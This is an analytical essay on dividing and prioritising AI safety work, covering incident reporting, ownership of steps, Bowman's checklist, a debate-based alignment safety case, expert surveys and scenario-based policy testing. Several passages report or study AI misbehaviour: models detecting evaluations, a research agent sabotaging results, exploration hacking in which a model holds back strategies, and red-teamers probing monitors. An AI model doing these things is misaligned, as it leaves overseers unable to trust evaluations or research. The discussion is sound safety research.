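Several of these steps address the five obstacles. A regulator can't observe what happens inside a company, so the developer has to notice and report incidents. The plan now depends on the developer reporting every incident, which won't happen if the developer overlooks or conceals one. A duty to report "events that will lead to serious harm" would require developers to know the future, so the definition has to list events they can recognise at the time, such as a model gaining access that nobody gave it. The deadlines of three and 30 days stop developers from postponing the work indefinitely.

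The 100% rule then shows that the table leaves out some work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that regulators may receive more reports than they can handle, so somebody has to sort them. Somebody also has to make the records of different databases compatible and prepare an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model. The Project Management Institute adds that projects combining people and AI systems often fail at a handover that nobody specified. In this case, a regulator might send a warning to a company where nobody is responsible for reading it. The rule also excludes work outside the project's scope. A survey of public attitudes to AI incidents might be worth doing, but it is not part of correcting faults.

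No existing body could take on the sixth step. An author could split it again, so that each country's regulator orders corrections from its own developers and passes warnings to the other regulators, but that helps only where a regulator already has the necessary powers. The United States does not even have a specific federal duty to report incidents. Where the authority is missing, the next step is to create it, which only a legislature can do. That may take years, unlike adding a missing sensor to the engineers' plane, so it needs its own line in the list. Assigning the work to a body without the power to do it would hide the gap.

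Even a new institution could not carry out some pieces. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, for example, no regulator can correct every copy. The list's author then has to weaken the goal or add an earlier step, such as a test before release.

### Five kinds of responsibility

The middle column of the table contains candidates, and a candidate may have no more than a loose connection with the step. At least five kinds of connection are easy to confuse:

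- **Interest.** An organisation thinks that somebody should complete the step.
- **Work.** Its staff spend time on the step.
- **Funding.** Somebody pays the organisation to do it.
- **Legal mandate.** A law gives the organisation the duty or the power to do it.
- **Answerability.** The organisation or its leaders will suffer some consequence, such as a fine or dismissal, if the step fails.

An organisation can have any of these without the rest. The volunteers behind an incident database may work for years without funding. A regulator may have a mandate but no engineers. A minister may have to resign over a failure that no one in the ministry could have prevented.

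An owner has accepted the step and has the means to complete it, so none of the five is ownership by itself. Funding supplies some of the means, and a mandate may supply authority. Answerability gives the owner a reason to finish and gives everyone else someone to ask, but it is hard to establish in AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for others to establish liability.

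KAOS similarly distinguishes wishing for a goal from being responsible for it. An agent wishes for a goal if it wants the goal achieved, and is responsible for it if it has committed to restricting its own behaviour to achieve it. Recording wishes helps engineers avoid assigning a goal to an agent that also wants something incompatible. By that test, a developer's leaders should not judge the safety of their own models.

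In aviation, the job of setting a safety threshold is clearly assigned. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so aircraft makers do not each choose their own. For failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour.

### How AI documents record responsibility

Documents about AI differ in what they assign and in how precisely they identify who it is assigned to. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, asked 272 experts who is responsible for each of 24 risks. Ziosi and colleagues identified the actors best placed to work on each of their open problems. The researcher Michael Dickens listed the organisations already working on various project ideas. BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, published a test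 for plans.

| Source | What it assigns | Whom it names | Type of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Risks | Seven classes of actor | Obligation, capability and causal influence |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Open problems | Classes of actor, including teams within companies | Being well placed to help |
| Dickens | Project ideas | Organisations | Current work |
| BlueDot | Actions | Whoever the plan's author chooses | Ownership, with a date and a motive |

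The experts in the MIT study gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", and judged users and the public most vulnerable. MIT concluded that the actors best able to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so. Other dangerous industries create that incentive with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which for AI are either new or absent. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't identify who should write or enforce the rules. The study's definition of a governance actor includes anyone who creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines, so a parliament, an inspectorate and a committee of engineers all qualify.

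MIT's measure of responsibility also combines three questions: whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. A developer might score highly because it causes a risk, and a government because it ought to prevent that risk, but neither score means that anyone has accepted the job. The risks are also too broad for one actor. "Power centralization", for example, would have to be split many times before anyone could promise to complete a piece of it.

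Ziosi and colleagues divide the work more finely, listing 39 open problems and identifying who should pursue each one. They name at least two classes of actor for every problem, and they include AI developers in 37. The two exceptions are how to stop companies gaming the categories that regulators put AI systems into, and how to keep outside assessors independent. Leaving developers out of those makes sense, because they would have an interest in the wrong answer. But naming developers for 37 of 39 problems does little to divide the work. The tags for government and developers in MIRI's agenda are similarly broad.

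For incident reporting, the paper lists developers' safety and policy teams, regulators, intergovernmental bodies, standards bodies, database operators and security experts from other fields. Most could do part of the work in the table above, but none could do all of it. A problem with several names listed against it may therefore need to be split further.

The paper also sorts its problems by type, which affects what an owner could promise. In 12 of them, including incident reporting, people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it properly, so an owner could commit to a result. Another eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, so an owner could promise only to investigate. The other 19 arise because AI fits badly with established methods of managing risk, and somebody may have to change a method before anyone can apply it.

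Dickens's review names organisations, so readers can check whether they are doing the work. The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned the review, and Dickens announced it in Philosophical Multicore's *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025). It lists seven groups that talk to policymakers about the risk of extinction from AI, but warns that some have at most one full-time person doing this. It lists three groups under drafting legislation, one of which is "now mostly defunct". Only one group directly pushes governments for an international treaty, although five others have a treaty as their ultimate goal, so counting all six would overstate how much of this work is being done.

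Such a list can also miss people. Dickens points out that draft laws often remain unpublished, so others may be writing them unseen. Still, a contact who had helped draft AI legislation said few people were doing it and wished there were more.

Dickens also found a proposal addressed to the wrong actor. An earlier author had suggested that AI decision-making should represent the interests of animals. An AI company could do that, but a charity couldn't. Dickens suggested that a charity could instead use its contacts at an AI company to persuade the company to do it. In KAOS terms, the charity's piece of the work has to be something it controls, which excludes the company's decisions.

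BlueDot's test is the most demanding. A plan must answer "who does what, when, how and why?", where "why" covers both the actor's own motive and the contribution to the wider goal. In its checklist, BlueDot asks whether each action has a clear owner and a timeline, and whether completing all the actions would leave the world in a good state. BlueDot also suggests that a plan should be specific enough to exclude some of the people who now work on AI safety. "Governments and developers should improve incident reporting" excludes almost nobody. It would be better to specify that a particular agency will publish a reporting form by 1 March, because a new law requires it to and its director must explain any delay to parliament.

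Plans generally fail the checklist if they require actors to work against their own interests. Taken alone, this rule could exclude necessary steps, since correcting a fault may cost a developer more than leaving it. The solution is usually to add another step, such as a fine for late corrections, which needs an owner too.

### Why "governments" is not an owner

Only individual actors, not a class of them, can accept a job, hire staff or miss a deadline. If a list assigns a step to "governments", each government can wait for another to act, as the signatories of the Paris Call can.

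Game theorists study this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every member of a group gains 2 points if at least one of them does a job, and that each member who does it pays 1 point. Someone who is alone will do the job, because 2 is more than 1. In a group of *n* members who can't coordinate, each may hold back in the hope that another will act. Let *q* be the chance that a given member holds back. In the equilibrium where all members behave alike, acting and waiting are equally attractive:

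2 − 1 = 2 × (1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹)

So *q*ⁿ⁻¹ is one half, and the chance that nobody does the job, *q*ⁿ, is one half raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). This chance rises with the number of potential owners, from 25 per cent for two to 42 per cent for five and 48 per cent for 20.

Real governments can talk to one another, which the model doesn't allow. They would have to use those talks to decide which of them will act, and listing "governments" as the owner leaves that decision to them. An author often can't decide it either. In that case it is more accurate to write "no owner; the EU's regulator is a possible candidate" than to name a whole class as the owner.

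### Recruiting owners for empty steps

Some gaps remain because nobody with the right skills has considered filling them. *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes how the nonprofit Atlas Computing tries to find such people. It identifies a problem that nobody owns, works out who has a stake in it, drafts milestones, finds early funders and recruits an expert to lead the work. Atlas says it takes responsibility for a problem until it can hand it to someone with the skills and resources to work on it full-time. It reasons that starting such a project requires more skills than one person is likely to have, but that many of them are needed only once, so Atlas can supply those and leave the rest to a specialist.

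Atlas gives an example from software security. A common proposal is to have one AI find flaws in software and another repair them, but the first AI would also be a powerful tool for attackers. Atlas favors formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A developer could then show that an updated program was free of certain faults without first compiling a list of the earlier version's faults, which an attacker could steal.

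The results so far are modest. Atlas Computing began in October 2023, building prototypes for a research programme on safer AI, and had raised nearly $1 million. It adopted the new strategy in 2025. That November its chief executive, Evan Miyazono, described a public list of opportunities to create new organisations (Miyazono 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*). By February 2026 he reported about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone, but Atlas was still recruiting and raising money for the team that would work on them (Miyazono 2026, *Atlas Computing updates*).

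Jason Gross ran experiments on formal verification that suggested current AI was good enough for meaningful progress, then left to start a company, Theorem Labs. Miyazono is designing a separate research organisation to build tools for writing and checking specifications. These are encouraging signs, but in neither case did Atlas find an empty step, recruit an outside leader and hand over the work. Atlas reported no such handover in its updates up to February 2026, which is unsurprising so soon after the change of strategy.

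The approach probably suits steps that a new company or charity could complete. A recruited leader could build a better incident database within a year or two but, even with good funding, could not order a developer to correct a fault, because that takes legal authority.

### When assigning every piece goes wrong

Assigning owners early can make a bad division permanent. If a legislature sets up an office to record separate AI incidents, the office will hire staff, buy software and write definitions for that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues note that some harms build up over time or appear only across society as a whole. Those harms would not fit the office's forms, and its staff would have reasons to resist starting again.

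Van Lamsweerde observed that a broad goal is usually more stable than any particular way of achieving it. That suggests assigning firm owners to the broad goals first and treating the narrow pieces as provisional. Managers of long or complex projects often can't divide everything until they know more, so Norman and colleagues similarly advise dividing the next stage in detail and leaving later stages broad. For an AI requirement, somebody could be responsible for dividing the later stages by a certain date.

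Other steps seem to need more than one owner. KAOS allows any number of agents to observe something but only one to control it, so engineers who want two controllers must split the thing in two. This works for a pump switch, but a treaty between the United States and China takes effect only if both governments agree to it, and neither can agree for the other, however the step is divided. An author can still separate the parts that each side controls, such as preparing its own draft and obtaining its own legislature's consent. For the small joint step that remains, the author should name an owner on each side and specify what happens if they disagree.

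A work package can involve 50 people and still have one person who must answer for it. The one-owner rule also allows deliberate duplication. If two evaluators test the same model so that one may catch what the other misses, each owns a complete test, and somebody else owns the decision about what to do if their results differ.

A capable owner of a broad goal may also work out the steps without help. Norman and colleagues accept that some projects need accountability only at a summary level. OpenAI built Control Room, its system for halting jobs, without an outsider listing the parts. The company had authority over its own researchers, software and computers, so it could discover what was missing and fix it. Splitting "be able to stop our own models" into 20 externally assigned pieces would probably have slowed the work.

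This is a good reason not to split too far, and the rule already allows for it, since splitting stops at the first actor who can complete the whole piece. But it is hard to judge whether an actor can. OpenAI could work out the steps for its own models, but it could not complete the industry-wide steps in the earlier audit, however ingenious it was. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the owner of a broad goal has found all the steps or only the convenient ones. The Project Management Institute's remedy is to write acceptance criteria for each package. For a system like Control Room, one criterion might be that an outside evaluator can choose a running job at random and see it stop within a minute. The company could then choose its own methods, and the evaluator would not need a list of the parts.

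## Lists with several levels

Splitting requirements until each piece has an owner produces many small pieces, and readers still need to know which ones matter. Many authors arrange such a list in levels. A few broad items at the top set the order of priority, and each detail takes its importance from the item above it. To judge a detail, a reader needs to know how much the broad item matters and how much of it would fail without that detail, but few lists include both.

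The top level can consist of periods of time, claims in an argument or subject headings, and a detail inherits something different from each.

### Goals ordered by stage

In *The Checklist*, Bowman sorted an AI developer's goals by how capable its best models would be when it had to meet them. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but wrote the list as a personal view and expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

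| Period | What the best models can do | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | They can't yet replace people in every remote job | 19 |
| "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework" | They begin to replace people in such jobs, including AI research | 6 |
| Life after that | They far exceed people in most areas | 0 |

Bowman deliberately left the last period empty because he expected that, by then, governments would be heavily involved and AI systems would be better than people at any remaining safety research. A company that had not already solved the main problems probably could not recover from a major error.

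Each goal takes its deadline from the period it belongs to, so staff know what to start now. But 19 goals share the first deadline, and Bowman did not rank them, though he mentioned a few priorities in passing. The top one was "perhaps" staying close to the leading edge of AI, subject to demanding safety limits, because a company without leading models could do little of the safety work. He also thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address was the lack of trusted outside organisations to judge whether a model is safe. That remark is in the text of the 16th goal, so someone who reads only the headings will miss it.

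A goal placed in the wrong period has the wrong deadline. Bowman put protection against the most capable state attackers in the second period. One commenter argued that thieves would badly want any model that made AI researchers more than five times as productive, and that such models would probably exist before the company had finished this work. Bowman and the commenter agreed about the goal and disagreed only about when the company had to meet it. Bowman did say he took the goals more seriously than the division into periods.

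Sorting by time also makes some subjects appear twice. AI welfare has one heading in the first period, for groundwork, and another in the second because the work continues. The number of headings is therefore poor evidence of what share of resources Bowman wanted it to receive. A critic nevertheless took the two headings as evidence that Bowman cared too much about short-term AI welfare. Another commenter replied that the planners of a wartime sabotage mission could reasonably devote two sections out of 19 to avoiding casualties, provided they could still make hard trade-offs. A third suggested giving AI welfare about 2.5 per cent of resources, compared with its 8 per cent of the headings.

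### Draft safety cases as a filter

Bowman had a better way to order the technical work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model needs to the harm it could do. He did not expect the company to be able to specify every test in advance for models that had nearly human-level autonomy or could plausibly help someone cause a catastrophe. For those models, it would have to produce a safety case instead. He proposed that Anthropic keep a few detailed draft safety cases for the situations it might face, and judge technical work by how likely it was to contribute to one of them.

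Suppose a draft safety case relies on the claim that a monitoring system will catch dangerous outputs. A project in which experts try to get past the monitor provides evidence for that claim, and the board uses the safety case to decide whether to release the model. A researcher can therefore trace the project's importance to the release decision. If no draft relies on a project's results, the project moves down the list.

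The filter is only as good as the drafts. Bowman hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would provide some of the strongest evidence. One commenter gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of reducing risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. If the commenter is right, drafts that rely on interpretability will direct staff to the wrong work and give them a documented justification for it. Bowman wanted the company to update the drafts often, which would help if someone noticed the error.

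He also discussed how detailed the policy's commitments should be. Vague commitments earn less trust and give other companies little guidance on how to behave. Commitments that are too detailed early on may put the effort in the wrong place and burden the company with busywork. To check for vagueness, he proposed the "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A well-written policy should make another developer that adopts it behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious, even if the person in charge there thinks concerns about AGI are mostly nonsense.

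These two aims conflict, because a sceptic can exploit any term the author left open. Bowman's compromise was to commit early to the procedure of making a safety case that meets some high-level criteria, and to work out the evidence when the company knew more about its models.

### What critics found missing

The largest goal by far in the second period is to fully solve the main problems of aligning AI systems that are well beyond human ability, or to achieve something almost as difficult that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. The developer must do this before the period ends. Bowman expected human-level AI systems to do much of the research.

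Mowshowitz compared Bowman's plan to that of the underpants gnomes, cartoon characters whose second step is a question mark and whose third is profit. He thought the world would be vastly better off if developers carried out Bowman's plan, but he could not find a method for solving alignment in it.

Another critic objected that Bowman had named no concrete research bets for this goal, and preferred a more modest one. Developers would build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and make them trustworthy enough to rely on even where people can't check the answers. The US government and its allies would then prevent anyone from building much smarter systems for some years. Someone replied that the US government was neither able nor willing to enforce such a ban worldwide, and was unlikely to become so within five years. The modest goal therefore also has a missing step, which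 governments would have to supply instead of researchers.

Others defended the original plan. One suggested filling the gap with synthetic training data, on the theory that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. Another pointed to early prototypes of automated research, including one in which language models helped devise new training methods. A sceptic answered that such results would not settle the argument, because the two sides mainly disagreed about whether methods that work on today's systems would still work on much more capable ones.

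Other critics thought that whole goals were missing. One named competition between developers, the chance that whoever controls an aligned AI will misuse it, and philosophical mistakes, and noted that Bowman mentioned wisdom only once, at the end. Readers had raised a similar objection to Karnofsky's playbook the year before. Another commenter distinguished an AI that follows instructions from one that does good things, and wanted at least a placeholder for a safety case about the second kind.

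Bowman's list contains a partial answer. The last goal of the second period is to offer AI tools that help people make high-stakes decisions, including tools for building consensus and forecasting. For the third period, Bowman hoped to pass the largest decisions to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. The critic who named the three omissions objected that Bowman had not considered whether those institutions would be able to do this. A placeholder heading would not solve that problem either, but it would let people see that nobody was working on it.

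### How the stages look in 2026

Parts of the second period have arrived before the work of the first is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work. Models can now also recognise some tests, as Bowman had warned. Apollo Research did not consider the results of its evaluation of Claude 4.6 reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often indicated that it suspected it was being tested.

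A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog is more pessimistic than the second period of Bowman's list allows for. Ideally, the post argues, developers would know enough about alignment to be confident that a model was aligned when their methods seemed to have worked. It says they are unlikely to reach that point in time, and even less likely to know if they have. Without that confidence, they would have to choose between giving up much of the help that AI could provide and trusting systems that might sabotage the research. Preparing to pause is the only goal on Bowman's list that directly covers this situation.

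Safety cases have become more common since 2024, as OpenAI's new requirement shows, but the industry still lacks the kind of outside judge that Bowman wanted. Casper and Mindermann noted that some companies have rewritten their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold or when new regulations took effect. A sceptic in charge of such a framework could probably rewrite it too, and the LeCun Test should expose this kind of failure, which is easy to miss.

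### Questions derived from an argument

Bowman proposed using draft safety cases to sort projects that people had already thought of, while the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses them to find new ones. Its alignment team sketches the argument a developer would need to make, looks for claims that nobody can yet support, and turns those gaps into research problems. The team thinks that without such a sketch, researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to study and neglect others that matter just as much. A talk by the team, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes the result as a breakdown into assumptions, empirical tests and methods that still need development.

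*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat more capable than people. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results that people can't detect.

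The proposed safeguard is to train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge or a simulation of one decides who won, and training rewards the winner. If the rules are right, honesty should be the best strategy. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
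3. Its error rate stays low once the company starts using it.
4. The company's setup can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim, that the systems play well, means here that neither could do much better by changing its strategy. For this to be true, realistic models must be able to play this well, training must have settled, and it must have settled at the right point and not at a worse one. The last condition could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-scoring strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back a strong counterargument. The developer therefore needs evidence that the models are not doing this, which calls for a project to test for it.

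Buhl and colleagues admitted that nobody knows how to get robust evidence of this, and called it a major gap. UK AISI's agenda proposes experiments to address it. In one, researchers would deliberately train models to hack exploration and then look for ways to prevent it. In another, they would freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. A machine-learning researcher could start on either experiment without working through the other three claims.

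A problem on this list is important because the argument fails unless it is solved. If no one can rule out exploration hacking, the first claim has no support, and excellent work on the other three cannot make up for that. This test is stricter than Bowman's filter, which a project passes if it seems likely to contribute something. The sketch also shows where evidence is missing, because Buhl and colleagues drew a box for each piece of evidence and left two blank. One should support their belief that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they described as mostly a hunch. The other should show that the debate is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities fed into it do not change the answer.

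The link to the wider goal is weaker, because debate is only one approach to alignment. If debate doesn't work, solving a problem that is essential to this safety case may be worth little. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They hoped that developers could combine it with independent arguments, so that a safety case might be decent even if every argument in it had flaws. No single argument would then be essential, so the problems that must be solved for any one argument to hold would matter less than the sketch alone suggests.

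One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to work but still found many of its problems useful. The same reader thought it lacked a type of problem, which was how an AI could safely learn vague concepts too large to define in advance. A contributor replied that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the alignment problem, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. Writing the sketch had therefore changed how important one item seemed, as well as adding new items.

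The agenda lists seven empirical problems and seven theoretical ones, and describes many of them as not yet concrete enough to work on. UK AISI later included debate among the research areas for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. It warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on an area as a sign of its importance. Much of the detail concerned debate and related methods because the institute's staff and collaborators had worked on those.

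The arguments have had little outside scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists safety case research from governments, companies and nonprofits, and reports that none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases has been formally peer reviewed. An unnoticed mistake near the top of such an argument would make some problems below it look essential when they are not. UK AISI meant its 2024 sketches to map the uncertainties and open problems, and did not expect them to inspire high confidence.

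### Measures grouped from below

An author can also collect the details first and create the top level afterwards. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risk. They tried using language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so people did it instead.

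The team began with the measures in four documents and tried sorting them in several ways, such as by the risk each measure addresses or by who would carry it out. They kept the arrangement that accommodated the most measures, then revised it three times as they added documents. It has 23 subcategories in four categories:

- operational processes, such as testing and monitoring (295 measures);
- governance and oversight (248);
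- transparency and accountability (171);
- technical and security measures (101).

The other 16 measures did not fit anywhere.

These categories help a regulator or company find measures and notice when two organisations use the same term for different things. "Red teaming", for example, can refer to many kinds of test by many kinds of people. But a measure's category does not indicate its importance, because the team chose the categories for how much they covered. The team also decided against grouping measures by actor, so the categories do not show who might be responsible for a measure.

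A reader might be tempted to use the counts as a ranking. Some of them look like this:

| Subcategory | Measures | Documents, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |

The number of measures depends heavily on how finely each document divides its subject. One document from the US standards agency NIST contributed 203 measures and one from the British government contributed 170, together 45 per cent of the total. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contributed only 16. If NIST had divided the same advice into half as many items, its influence on the counts would have halved.

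Counting documents avoids this problem. By that count, whistleblower protection is as common as data governance, although it has less than a fifth as many items. But a measure can appear in 13 documents because it is familiar from other industries or easy to write down. Alignment may be rare because no one can write a standard procedure for something that researchers don't yet know how to do. Saeri and colleagues cautioned that a measure's frequency does not necessarily reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. They wanted further research on whether the rare measures are neglected or only seldom mentioned.

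The items left outside the four categories are also a reason for caution. They include "safety culture" and "testimonies to policymakers", and if Segerie is right that political will is the scarcest resource, the testimonies are among the most valuable measures in the collection.

Saeri and colleagues want to link every measure to the risks it addresses. Each measure's importance could then be based on the severity of those risks, perhaps using the expert severity ratings from MIT's Delphi study. Peter Slattery, who worked on both projects, told MIT Sloan that a key aim of the study was to work out who needs to do what differently. Seven of the 13 documents already link their measures explicitly to risks. The other six contributed 292 measures, and someone would have to decide which risks each of those addresses. Even then, every measure linked to a severe risk would be rated as important,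 including any that don't work, because the collection does not record effectiveness or cost.

### Asking experts to rate the details

Experts can rate the details directly, so that no detail has to inherit anything. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, tried this with technical research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. Each expert chose the categories they knew and rated the areas inside them from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

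- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. The top level served only to send people to questions they could answer. These were the five highest scores, with the number of ratings in brackets:

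| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
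| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 took part. They provided 546 assessments, or about five per area. Twenty-nine areas received too few ratings to analyse, so more than a quarter of the list has no rank. A reader who sees only the results could easily mistake the unranked areas for ones that experts rejected.

The order of the leading areas could easily change. First place depends on three people's ratings of importance, and if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues also meant their 15 most promising areas to include only those averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. They described the results as directional, which seems right. The preference for practical tests over theory is better supported than any individual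 rank, because it recurs across many areas.

Another weakness of comparing categories is that different people rated different categories, and many probably rated their own field. Areas in a field with more enthusiastic specialists will rank higher even if the work is no more valuable. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check for this.

The importance scale also doesn't separate severe harms from far worse ones. An expert could strongly agree that one area would help prevent a disaster with 200 deaths and that another would help prevent human extinction, and both areas would score 5. The scores would then hide the difference that matters most to someone mainly worried about losing control of AI.

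Tractability depends on the size of the budget. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance, as high as tests for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise was about 13. The researchers listed it separately with eight other important but difficult areas, many of them in computer security, and suggested larger programmes lasting two to five years. A government with $500 million might reasonably start with the areas that rank lower because they are difficult.

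### Priorities set by agreement

The Singapore Consensus came from discussion rather than ratings. Its writers based a draft on the International AI Safety Report and other attempts to set research priorities, then sent it to a steering committee and conference participants for several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of competing American and Chinese companies. They met in Singapore in May 2026 and published the result in July.

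The top level has four parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand failures. The contributors made the last a separate part in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The parts describe successive lines of defence, which is a reason to do some work on each but not to put any one first.

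Casper and Mindermann singled out three groups of priorities, mainly because of events in the previous year: preventing and withstanding the growing misuse of AI, making downloadable models safer as they approach the ability of the best closed ones, and finding ways to test and control models that can undermine oversight. One reason for the third was that models were getting better at recognising tests. Readers can therefore check the reason for each priority and drop the priority if circumstances change. The drawback is that recent events crowd out problems that have not yet caused incidents. Seeking agreement can also exclude proposals, since one that half the participants considered vital and the other half considered useless would probably not survive several rounds of comments.

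The contributors also sorted the priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, with roughly four to six research directions in each. They did not rank the areas or the directions within them. For child safety, they judged the science comparatively mature and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder who treated every item as a gap in knowledge would therefore spend some money on research where the real need was to get existing methods used.

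The Consensus and the survey overlap on tests of dangerous abilities and on systems of many interacting agents, which is mild evidence that these areas deserve attention. Their disagreements are harder to interpret because the survey covered only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings. It probably excluded much of what the Consensus added in its fourth part, and an area missing from the tree can't get a high rank, however highly the experts think of it.

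### Where the levels come apart

A tree gives each detail one place, but some details serve several goals. The Singapore contributors found five directions relevant to all seven of their policy areas, including agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting and secure ways for outsiders to test models. They listed these separately. Without that extra list, a reader who saw incident reporting under cyberattacks could miss its relevance to the other six areas.

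Filing a step under only one of the goals it serves can make it look less valuable than it is. Suppose three goals are worth 40, 35 and 25 points. One step achieves a fifth of the first goal, so it is worth 8 points. Another achieves a tenth of each goal, so it is worth 10. If the author files the second step under the third goal alone, it appears to be worth 2.5 points, well below the first. The author can fix this by listing every goal that a step serves, but the list is then no longer a simple tree.

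Branches also go out of date, and this is easier to notice in some kinds of tree than in others. Three of the 14 problems in UK AISI's agenda are about stability, which Buhl and colleagues thought future debate methods might not need. If someone finds such a method, readers can see from the argument that these three problems have lost most of their purpose. The MIT categories don't make such changes visible. If models learned to recognise every test, testing and auditing would still be the largest group, with 127 measures. The survey closed in March 2025, and its authors noted within months that models designed to reason at length had raised new problems.

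Ranking only the top level causes a different mistake. Suppose an author ranks goal A, worth 60 points, above goal B, worth 40, and each goal depends on three details that require equal resources.

| Goal | Best detail | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 3 |

A funder who can afford three details and follows the ranking will complete goal A for 60 points, but the best three details on the list are worth 85. The ranking of the goals was correct, but the funder assumed that everything under A was more important than anything under B. Readers may make the same assumption about MIRI's stars when a single star covers a question and all its sub-questions. The author could prevent most of the loss by marking the best detail under each goal, without ranking all six. The funder would then choose the first two grants correctly and need more thought only for the third.

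## Writing the plan as a dated scenario

Filing each step under a goal shows readers what the step is for, but not whether there will be time to finish it before something else depends on it. Writing the plan as a story with dates is one way to find out. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, proposed that anyone who recommends an AI policy test it by writing out, event by event, a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

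The author starts from the present, introduces the policy and keeps asking what happens next. At each point the author also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor has an obvious move it hasn't made, the author must add the move or explain why the actor holds back. When the story stops being believable, the author changes the policy and tries again. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast *AI 2027* similarly, working one period at a time to the end, then scrapping it and writing it again.

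Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compared the test to asking construction firms for a blueprint and cost estimates. No client would hire a firm merely for submitting these, but requiring them makes unrealistic bids easier to spot.

### Six weaknesses

The AI Futures Project described six weaknesses that writing a story can expose. One is the applause light, a proposal that appeals to values nobody opposes but has little substance. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI may be an example. To turn it into a story, its author would have to write down which countries take part and what they do when they disagree, and might discover that the proposal doesn't cover this.

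Writing a dated scenario can also expose bad analogies. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people again. In a scenario where AI does all knowledge work, office workers move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. The author then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon AIs doing research will automate the manual ones too.

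Some proposals don't describe what happens after their goal is reached. The group's example is "Beat China to AGI", taken from the writer Gwern, who asked what the United States would do with a year's lead while China raced to catch up. The slogan would be compatible with sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China a licence or simply enjoying a year of rapid growth.

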